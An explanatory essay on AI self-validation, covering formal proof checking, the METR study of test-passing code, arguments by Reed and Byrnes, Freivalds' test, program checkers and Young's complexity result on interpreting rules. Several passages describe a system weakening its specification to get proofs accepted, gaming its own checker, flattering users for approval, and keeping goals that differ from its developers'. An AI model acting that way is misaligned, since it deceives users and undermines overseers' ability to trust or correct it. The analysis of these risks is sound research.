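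These results matter for self-validation because the translation was least reliable on incorrect steps, which a check is supposed to catch. A system that translates its own reasoning may carry a misunderstanding into both the specification and the proof. If training rewards it for accepted proofs, it also has an incentive to weaken the specification.

People can reduce the problem by reading the specification themselves, which is far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which checking the translation means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The reader still has to check which claims the formal statements cover. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers claiming that a space can have the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning a different notion of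 which functions on it are smooth. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space. The papers also claim there are infinitely many, which that check didn't cover.

### Two formal checks from October 2026

When OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, the specification problem was close to minimal. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it states that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than the worst case. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version followed the next day. Mathematicians already knew what they wanted to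 prove, so they didn't have to invent a specification and only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture.

Even here, people still had work to do after Lean verified the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and explains that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Lean establishes that the conjecture is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and what else the method might prove. Quanta Magazine reports that formal proofs accompanied only about a third of the hundreds of results OpenAI announced on 6 October. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

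Few software specifications are as settled as the statement of a famous conjecture. Anthropic and the company Theorem addressed this by reusing tests that people had already written. Many open-source projects have *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to look for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would make the program fail, whereas fuzzing checks only some of those inputs. While working on the proof, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

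The researchers also avoided the trouble SysMoBench found with Etcd by working on the compiled machine code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the total as 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee is limited to 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, and assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The guarantee may not hold if the real machine behaves differently from the model.

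The larger limitation is in the property itself. "Doesn't crash" suits almost any program, which is why the researchers could apply it to so many libraries, but a program can run without crashing and still return the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. The researchers tried four ways of having language models find them, and the simplest methods worked best. To catch errors that the general-purpose test misses, a model has to judge what the program is for before it can tell that the program is doing the wrong thing.

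A written standard can sometimes replace that judgement. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. That is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes, and it was possible because people had already agreed in writing on what the code should do.

### Code that passes its tests

Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that "AI auto-graders" accept on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), but the grader in that study is an ordinary test suite, not an AI system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had already passed the test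 suite. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each fix.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR scored models relative to that figure, so a model whose fixes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The maintainers also looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected good work on only one. If the maintainers' opinion counts as ground truth, the test suite was nearly complete but far from sound.

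Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so METR's result doesn't mean that half of the passing fixes were wrong. More tests could in principle catch the missed bugs, but it is much harder to test whether the next programmer will understand the code.

The METR study doesn't support Reed's suggestion that developers can raise benchmark scores without raising the rate at which maintainers accept the work. In METR's data the acceptance rate rose too, with a large jump between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It may have risen more slowly than the test scores, but METR calls the evidence for that weak. When the comparison includes only the best model at each date, the difference is less than half as large and not statistically significant. METR also gave the models a single attempt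 with no feedback, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well over a year old, so the finding is better evidence about test suites than about what AI systems can do.

The maintainers aren't a perfect standard either, since they rejected about a third of the work their own projects had accepted. Reviewers may also treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automated tests. For reorganised code that should behave exactly as before, 146 of them rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one and 21 rated it higher. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the true effect of authorship may be smaller.

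### Reed's argument

Reed uses the METR result in a wider argument against the common expectation that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly become superhuman at everything else, perhaps without leaving the data centre. Reed thinks an isolated system would only appear to do so. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The system's scores would improve on the tests it had, but nobody inside the data centre could tell whether it had become any better at the tasks the tests stood for.

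Reed first argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, Reed cites the unevenness of AI abilities, such as a model that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Companies that build training exercises for AI models describe an engineer spending a week fixing one observed weakness, which would be unexpected if a single general ability were growing. This evidence shows that practice helps, but not how far its benefits spread. OpenAI's model hadn't practised proving the local smoothing conjecture, because nobody had a proof to train it on, but it had presumably practised a great deal of other mathematics. A reader of Reed's essay similarly objects that neural networks sometimes improve at new problems quite suddenly after long training, and that nobody knows where the threshold lies.

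Reed argues that for most tasks the material to practise on doesn't exist. If the internet had never existed, training an AI system to program would require people to write the example code by hand, which Reed guesses would take tens of billions of hours. He thinks most other work is in this position now. Plenty of text describes how to negotiate or raise money, but very little of it records the steps people took and what happened as a result. Training on it is like teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. A system that learns more from each example is no better off if the data is missing altogether.

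Programming is Reed's main exception, because the text is the work itself. That probably helps explain AI's rapid progress in programming. But programs are also easy to test, which fits what the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the verifier's law, that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. If ease of checking matters more than the supply of examples, better checks could help AI improve in other fields without vast new records of people at work. Reed also accepts that AI companies can get realistic practice in some legal, marketing and communications work by being their own customers.

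Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a system could simulate the practice it needs. First, the system would have to judge its own simulated attempts at a task it doesn't yet understand. The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What people will pay for a new product depends on preferences and local knowledge spread across millions of people. Some of these don't exist until people encounter the product, so even a very intelligent simulator couldn't look them up beforehand.

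Hayek's point is sound but doesn't rule out useful simulation. Founders launching a product don't know exactly how customers will respond, but experienced founders usually guess better than beginners. A simulation is useful for practice if it is right often enough to teach something, even if it falls well short of reproducing the market. Reed's point is strongest where success depends on small differences in what people want, or where other people respond to the system's plans with plans of their own.

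Reed also considers a system that leaves the data centre knowing little about the world but able to learn extremely fast. He doubts that researchers could develop such a system without a varied supply of real problems to test it on, and adds that evolution had such a supply. This seems to me the weakest step in his argument if evolution is the model, because human ancestors didn't face problems in law, chemistry or software, and people learned those anyway. Tests on unfamiliar games and old scientific data might likewise select for a general ability to learn. Reed would still be right that the system needs to learn from the world, but it might not need much time there.

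### Judgement and the use of evidence

Byrnes wrote before Reed and was answering Quintin Pope, but his reply also applies to Reed. If new evidence were the only limit on progress, one could measure how far an AI system had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its laboratory datasets and training runs. Byrnes calls this idea nonsense because progress also depends on judgement. He compares evidence to fuel and judgement to steering.

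The METR study illustrates this. Every fix already had a test result, but only someone who understood the projects could see how little the tests covered. METR then had to decide to ask maintainers, and think to include human-written fixes for comparison. Without that comparison, rejections caused by the maintainers' usual fussiness would have looked like failures by the AI models.

Byrnes's reply weakens Reed's timetable more than Reed's main claim. Good judgement can reduce the amount of evidence a system needs, perhaps by a lot, so businesses' slow adoption of AI doesn't set a fixed limit on AI progress. But judgement can't supply a fact that nobody has observed and that doesn't follow from what is already known. A system also can't confirm that its judgement has improved in some field by consulting that judgement alone. Reed and Byrnes still disagree about how far a system can get on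 a given amount of evidence, and neither provides a measurement.

Reed's isolated data centre is also an extreme case. He accepts that an AI company could build its own factories or take over whole lines of business to get the evidence it needs. That would be slow and expensive, but the company wouldn't have to wait for customers to adopt its products.

### Questions on which the world returns no verdict

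Evidence from the world could eventually settle all of these questions, but it may not settle what a system ought to value. Byrnes quotes a passage from *AGI Ruin* (2022), where the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" at false beliefs but not at wrong goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but a wrong goal needn't cause any wrong predictions.

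Suppose one AI assistant wants its users to be well informed and another wants their approval. During testing, users approve of accurate answers, so the two behave identically. They differ only when flattery wins more approval than accuracy. The approval-seeker has no false beliefs for an experiment to correct. As in the specification problem, a limited set of tests fits more than one goal, just as it fits more than one program. But a programmer who discovers a bug wants to fix it, whereas a system that discovers its goal differs from its developers' has no reason, by its own standards, to change.

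Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a liking for sex and sweet food rather than a wish to maximise their descendants. By the time people invented contraception, they understood the world far better, but their behaviour no longer served the original target of leaving many descendants. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, whose essays Byrnes reviews, think this makes the outcome sound worse than it is. Humans haven't died out, most still want children at some point, and their descendants might one day settle other planets.

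Byrnes answers with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans to leave as many descendants as possible and returns after 100,000 years. Byrnes argues that Ev would be surprised, and that developers might be similarly surprised by an AI system that keeps inventing new options for itself. Whether Ev would be pleased depends on what Ev wanted, which readers can decide for themselves because Ev is fictional. The story therefore doesn't show that the surprise would be unpleasant, but it does show that a design can pass every test available at the time without determining what happens later.

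Pope and Millidge's point that people's wishes are fairly easy to learn is a stronger objection. What people want is a matter of fact, so evidence can expose mistaken beliefs about it. For example, an assistant that misjudges its user's wishes will get complaints. A commenter on Byrnes's review adds that developers give AI models a far more detailed account of human values than evolution gave people, including court decisions, works of philosophy and millions of personal stories. This is a good reason to expect AI models to have accurate beliefs about human values, but Yudkowsky's claim is about whether a system will care about those values, which accurate beliefs don't guarantee.

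Developers can also use ongoing human approval as the external check on a system's goals. Byrnes thinks this works well for current AI models but would become difficult if a system were making discoveries faster than people could follow. He also doubts that human preferences are always a good standard. For example, governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and he thinks the risk of catastrophe far outweighs the benefits. An AI system that deferred to those governments would help with the research. If it tried to talk them out of it instead, it would be relying on its own view of what is good, and their preferences could no longer serve as the test of whether that view was right.

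Byrnes describes one way around this, which he calls a cop-out. People don't know what the next generation will value, but they are generally content to leave the future to it. Developers could similarly give AI systems human-like social and moral instincts, then accept whatever values the systems developed through learning and reflection. Developers would not need an outside check on those values, but they would have to trust the instincts and reflection that produced them.

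## When an answer can be checked without knowing the right one

For some questions, a system can quickly test any proposed answer without an answer key or an experiment. In a sudoku, for example, every row, column and 3×3 box of the 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard one can take an hour of trying digits and backtracking. To check a finished grid, you only need to compare it with the printed clues and confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes follows the rule.

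Computer scientists describe this situation with a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the problem is whether a sudoku of any given size can be completed, the certificate is a completed grid. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that solving is sometimes far harder than checking, but nobody has proved it.

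The definition covers only "yes" answers. If a program reports that a grid has no solution, there is no completed grid to check, and no known type of short certificate works for every such grid.

### Freivalds' test

Checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, can take much less computation than producing it. The schoolbook way to multiply two n×n matrices A and B takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, or n³ altogether, which is a billion for n = 1,000.

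Suppose a program claims that the product is C. In 1979 Freivalds published a way to test the claim without computing AB:

1. Draw a random vector r, a column of n numbers that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

The order of multiplication reduces the computation the test needs. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, and the test does this three times, so one trial with n = 1,000 takes about 3 million multiplications.

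For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns C, which has 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), whereas Cr is (22, 51), so the test rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the test misses the error. The test catches the error for two of the four possible vectors.

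A wrong C never does better than that. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call it d, and say it is in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d·rⱼ + s

where s is the contribution of the rest of the row. This sum has one value when rⱼ is 0 and a different value when rⱼ is 1, so at most one of the two can be zero. Since rⱼ is equally likely to be either, the wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the schoolbook billion. A correct C always passes, as Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, points out, so the test is complete and very nearly sound.

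Repeating this test is much more useful than asking a language model the same question again, because the random vectors are independent, whereas the model's answers tend to contain the same mistakes. But the program must not have access to the vectors before it produces C, or it could construct a wrong C that gives the same results as AB on all of them. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) describes checking a product without randomness, and faster than multiplying, as a longstanding challenge.

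Until recently, nobody knew whether Freivalds' check would keep its speed advantage over multiplication. Researchers had reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices from n³ to about n^2.37, and many expected the exponent to reach 2 eventually, which would have made multiplying large matrices hardly slower than checking the result. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two results from OpenAI. In October its models found a method with exponent 9/4, for which *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. In November OpenAI released a proof, which it also formalised in Lean, that no method has a lower exponent. By that result, multiplying takes about n^2.25 steps and checking takes about n², so checking is faster for large matrices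 whatever multiplication method the program uses.

The gap between checking a matrix product and computing it grows slowly with matrix size. OpenAI's manuscript gives n^(9/4)/2 as the minimum number of multiplications or divisions needed to multiply two n×n matrices, although the Lean version covers only the exponent. For n = 1,000 that is 2.8 million, slightly less than the 3 million in one trial of Freivalds' test. By this bound, a single trial needs fewer of these operations than computing the product once n exceeds 1,296, and 20 trials need fewer once n exceeds about 207 million. In practice the test saves work at much smaller sizes, because the programs people use need far more operations than the theoretical minimum.

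### Programs that check other programs

Freivalds' test works however the program arrived at C. The computer scientist Manuel Blum turned this idea into a general theory of *program checkers*, which *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops. A checker examines a program's output on one input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. It must almost always accept if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject if the output being checked is wrong. If that output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

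Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, note that every problem a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares the answers. A useful checker therefore has to be much faster than solving the problem. Theirs checks *modular exponentiation*, which means finding the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m, a calculation used in RSA encryption. It relies on the identity

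aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ

Suppose a program returns 4 as the remainder when 3⁵ is divided by 7. The checker picks f = 2 at random and runs the program on 3² and 3⁷, getting the correct remainders, 2 and 3. Because 3⁵ × 3² = 3⁷, 4 × 2 should also leave a remainder of 3. It leaves 1, so at least one of the program's answers is wrong. The correct remainder for 3⁵ is 5, which passes the check because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves 3.

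A program can satisfy this identity and still be wrong. For example, a program that answers 1 to every question always satisfies it, because 1 × 1 = 1. Kompella and Adleman's checker therefore starts with cases it can easily work out itself, such as a¹ and the squares of random numbers. From these it establishes step by step that the program is right about most larger exponents, before using the identity to test the answer in question. Consistency among the program's answers is good evidence here because the checker has checked some of them against its own calculations.

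The number of multiplications is proportional to log log b for the checker and to log b for the fastest known way to do the calculation. For an exponent b with 2,048 binary digits, log log b is about 11 and log b is about 2,048, although the checker also has a larger constant factor.

Checkers can sometimes verify "no" answers too. Two networks are *isomorphic* if you can turn one into the other by relabelling its points. A program that says two networks are isomorphic can prove it by supplying the relabelling, but a program that says they aren't has no obvious proof to supply. The checker can still test the second program, using a method mentioned in a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. The checker secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, scrambles its labels and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to the first network. If the two networks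 aren't isomorphic, a correct program always gets this right. If they are, scrambled copies of the two look alike, so the program can only guess which one the checker picked and has a 50% chance of failing each round.

It is often easier to have the program supply evidence with every answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues call such a program a certifying algorithm in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010). Two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, adopted the approach after a bug in their software library made it reject some networks when testing whether they could be drawn without crossing lines, although they could. Another of their examples is testing whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins different colours. The program supplies the colouring if it answers "yes" and a loop with an odd number of links if it answers "no". Such a loop proves that no colouring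 exists, because the colours would have to alternate around it. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or why every network that can't be coloured contains one.

*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) extends the idea to all computations. Under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate showing that its result is correct, but the certificate can't show that the program was the right one to run. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes similar work on AI, including "self-proving models" that prove to a fixed verifier that their outputs are correct, though people still have to design the verifier by hand.

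All these methods need a precise specification, and most also need some mathematical structure that lets checking take little computation. Freivalds' test relies on being able to multiply in a different order, and the exponentiation checker relies on the rule for adding exponents. A request for a persuasive speech has neither a precise specification nor this kind of structure. Questions about the physical world may be precise but still lack such a test. For example, a precise definition of a drug isn't enough to determine whether it works. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that a verifier can settle whether a proof is correct even if the AI system found it by a lucky guess, but that no derivation from axioms and definitions can settle whether something learned from data is correct.

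Where these methods apply, a system can validate its own answers without new evidence from the world. It can run Freivalds' test on a matrix product nobody has computed before, and the result is trustworthy as long as the system does the arithmetic correctly and draws the vectors at random.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* sets out the law that AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, and lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

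- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the solution's quality.
- The checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes large numbers of solutions and keeps improving the best ones, works on problems whose solutions can be checked without knowing the best one, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Geometry determines whether the 11 hexagons fit, and the smaller the outer hexagon, the better the solution. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Adding two 900-digit numbers is in between, because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it.

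Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or test cases. But somebody has to solve the problem before they can write an answer key. A key is therefore useful for training a system on solved problems, but on unsolved ones the system needs a check that works without the right answer, as Freivalds' test does.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The law is still plausible, since a training method that rewards good answers has to identify them. Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Whether that is right depends heavily on what "possible"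 means. You can check a guess at an encryption key almost instantly, but if all wrong keys fail in the same way, a failed guess doesn't help you choose the next one.

Another of Wei's examples is less convincing. He says that building a site like Instagram takes engineers years, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but can't easily tell whether a stranger could read private messages, because that depends on everything an attacker might try.

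### When checking is harder than producing

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that verification isn't easier than generation in general. His example is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is easy, since it only has to print a word and stop, but no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

One reply is that this compares producing one program with judging all programs, which are different tasks. When the question is fixed, checking an answer can't be much harder than finding one, because a checker can always solve the problem itself and compare answers.

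Another reply is that the difficulty comes from borderline cases, which a customer can refuse. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and somebody brings you one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller one. If you ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one you receive does, you can send it back or demand a proof. The checker gives up completeness to keep its soundness, meaning that it rejects some correct answers so as not to accept wrong ones. This works well when the producer can easily supply a clearer answer, but poorly when the only good answers are hard to check.

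Sending unclear answers back doesn't protect you from a wrong answer that looks clearly right. An attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while the checker has to search everywhere. Wentworth's critics respond that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so people could have other AI systems look for holes. This would help a lot, but confirming holes one at a time never establishes that none are left. The sudoku that has no solution presents the same difficulty, because no single example can prove that something doesn't exist.

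The critics also ask for an example of a flaw that people couldn't recognise even after somebody pointed it out. Wentworth's side answers that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so not having seen any is only weak evidence that they are rare. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are common.

A producer also has an advantage over a checker, because it can stay within what it understands, while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. You can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but someone given the result may have to work very hard to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes, unless you tell them the primes. Many websites avoid this kind of problem by letting users format comments with only a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to tell whether an arbitrary piece of HTML is harmless.

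This partly favours self-validation, because a system that checks its own output can remember the two primes and can limit itself to programs it knows how to check. But when training or repeated revision searches for outputs that pass, the system can act as an adversary to its own checker without anyone intending it.

The answers to many everyday questions are hard to check for reasons a faster computer wouldn't fix. Somebody buying a fridge may want the one that best serves their long-term values but not know how to write a test for that, which is the specification problem again. In other cases the specification is clear but the information needed for the check is missing. Suppose 100 people each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. If it fails at launch, the person who built one connector can't tell from the failure whether the connector was good.

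### Checking one's own reading of the rules

In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) asks how hard it is for an AI system to verify that it has correctly interpreted the rules meant to govern it. In Young's deliberately simple model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints forbid some combinations. The problem is to determine whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

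Suppose the rules tell a system to be helpful, to be honest and to protect privacy. In Young's example, the terms have these meanings:

| Term | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users request | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

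Two constraints limit which meanings can be combined. Providing what users request is incompatible with not recording conversations, because the system needs the history to respond well. Correcting misconceptions requires the best-interests meaning of "helpful", because a correction may go against what the user asked for. Three terms with two meanings each give eight combinations, five of which satisfy both constraints. With n such terms, there are 2ⁿ combinations.

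Young proves that this problem is *NP-complete*, which means it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem there. The proof starts from 3-SAT, which was already known to be NP-complete. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether you can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Young replaces each variable with an ambiguous term whose two meanings stand for true and false, and each clause with a constraint. The constraints have a consistent reading exactly when the clauses have a solution. A fast method for finding consistent readings would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

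This worst-case result means that no method is fast on every possible set of rules, unless P equals NP, but it doesn't show that any particular set is hard. Twenty terms have about a million combinations, which a computer can try in a moment. In Young's own example, each constraint involves only two terms, and problems of that kind can be solved quickly however many terms there are. The proof needs constraints that link three terms. So Young's suggestion that a system can't be checking completely if it responds quickly to complex rules holds only for the hard cases. Young does recognise that structure matters, and recommends writing rules that overlap as little as possible, so that settling one meaning settles the next.

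Young argues that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for inputs on which a check fails. That is a good reason not to rely on average performance. But attackers don't normally write a system's rules, so they may not be able to make this problem hard. Young also compares the result to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. But the proof doesn't show that jailbreaks work because of computational difficulty. They might work because training never covered the situation.

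The result is also more about finding a reading than checking one. Given a choice of meanings, a system can quickly check it against each constraint. Young's proof uses this fact to show that the problem is in NP.

Young concludes that systems will need approximations and external verification. The argument supports the need for approximations in hard cases, but an external verifier would face the same computation and would have no advantage without more information. The people who wrote the rules have more information, because they know what they meant. In the example, a system could work out by itself that the rules are consistent and still have five readings to choose from. Young conjectures that showing that all valid readings agree on the terms that matter for safety is even harder. If a system finds two readings that disagree, Young recommends that it stop or ask a person which one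 was intended.

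## What self-validation would have to deliver

A system that asks people which reading of its rules they intended hasn't answered the question, but it has recognised that it can't answer it alone. Whether that counts as self-validation depends on the standard. There are at least six candidates, roughly from strongest to weakest:

- The system never accepts a wrong answer.
- It certifies that each answer meets a stated specification.
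- It gives each answer a calibrated confidence.
- It picks the better of several answers more often than chance would.
- Its judgement improves with use.
- It knows when to seek outside evidence.

A useless system can meet the wording of any of these, so each needs something added before it is worth having.

### Meeting the wording and missing the point

A checker that rejects every answer never accepts a wrong one. Blum and Kannan's definition of a program checker excludes such a checker, because it requires a checker to also accept the output of a correct program.

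*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar goal for checkers of step-by-step reasoning. On most problems, the checker must accept at least some correct solutions and no faulty ones. A low error rate isn't enough, because a generator can keep trying until something passes. If a checker accepts 1% of faulty solutions, a generator that can't solve the problem has a 63% chance of getting a faulty solution accepted within 100 independent attempts.

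Training such a checker can require many problems with known solutions. If the learner is given every approved solution to each training problem, the number of problems it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible checkers, which is about 14 for a million checkers. If it is given just one correct solution per problem, the number can grow in proportion to the number of checkers, presumably because one solution doesn't show whether an unfamiliar step is wrong or correct but different. In both cases, someone has to supply correct solutions.

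Certification fails when the specification is too weak. A specification that requires only ascending order would accept (2, 2, 2) as a sorted version of (5, 9, 2). *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a sorting program that also reports where each item came from. For the correct output (2, 5, 9), the report is (3, 1, 2), because the 2 was third in the input, the 5 was first and the 9 was second. The checker confirms that the output is in order, that each item matches the input at the reported position, and that no position appears twice. The output (2, 2, 2) fails because all three items would have to come from position 3.

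That repair works because someone noticed what the specification had left out. *VReAct* (2026) points out that a fixed rule passes any error it doesn't cover. Writing a checker can help people notice such gaps. McConnell and colleagues report that doing so exposed hidden assumptions in their software library, including a program that worked only if every point in a network had at least one link.

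A system can meet the calibration standard by reporting its average accuracy, say 60%, for every answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that good overall calibration can coexist with large errors in particular subjects. If half the questions are arithmetic, where the system is right 90% of the time, and half are law, where it is right 30% of the time, 60% is 30 points too low for arithmetic and 30 points too high for law. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) distinguishes calibration from the quality this system lacks, sharpness or refinement, which it traces to work by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983.

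*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of getting a confidence score from a model. Their calibration errors were almost the same, between 0.036 and 0.043. But a score based on consensus had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence, meaning that its high and low scores corresponded to larger differences in accuracy. A useful standard would therefore require both calibration and resolution, and measuring either normally requires labels.

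A system can beat chance at picking answers without judging whether they are right. Suppose it always chooses between one right answer and one wrong one, and a tenth of the wrong answers stop mid-sentence. If it rejects those and otherwise guesses at random, it will choose correctly 55% of the time. Skill at picking may also be limited to one subject. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested a scorer that combines many weaker ones. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86–93% accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with about 81% when language models judged the answers. On graduate-level science questions, the same method gave about 43%, worse than a single call to one of those judges.

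The standard that judgement should improve with use is harder to define, because a system can easily mistake consistency for improvement. A student who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, gets faster with practice, and rechecking gives the same answer more reliably. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same danger in economic theory done with AI, where a false lemma that both the proposer and the verifier believe would pass undetected. But the student could discover the mistake without a teacher by noticing that 2/5 is less than 1/2, when adding a third to a half should make it larger. An internal check can expose a misconception if it uses a different method from the original work.

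Judgement can also get worse with use. *NOVA* (2026) analyses a system that keeps whatever its checker accepts and builds on it. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of valid results and 5% of invalid ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are valid, the system keeps 90 valid results and 45 invalid ones. If discoveries become harder and only 10 in 1,000 proposals are valid, it keeps 9 valid results and about 50 invalid ones. The invalid results influence later proposals, which leads to more errors.

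A system that always asks for outside evidence never fails to ask when it should, but it is as useless as the checker that rejects everything, because people end up doing all the checking. A better rule weighs the loss from asking against the expected loss from being wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* sets out such a rule for choosing whether to commit to an answer, check it, try another approach, go back or abstain. Suppose an undetected error means a loss of 100 units and a decisive test means a loss of 10. The system should test an answer that is 82% likely to be right, since the expected loss without the test is 18, but not one that is 98% likely to be right, since the expected loss is only 2.

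This makes the last standard harder to meet than it looks. A system that reports 60% for every answer would make the same decision every time, and the student who is sure about fractions would never ask. The system also has to identify which evidence would help. If it makes the same arithmetic error in every attempt, running the calculation as a program will help, but further attempts probably won't.

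### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 it accepts, 54 are right, so acceptance raises the chance of being right from 60% to about 82%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the general formula:

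P(right | accepted) = πv / (πv + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of answers that are right, v is the share of right answers the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

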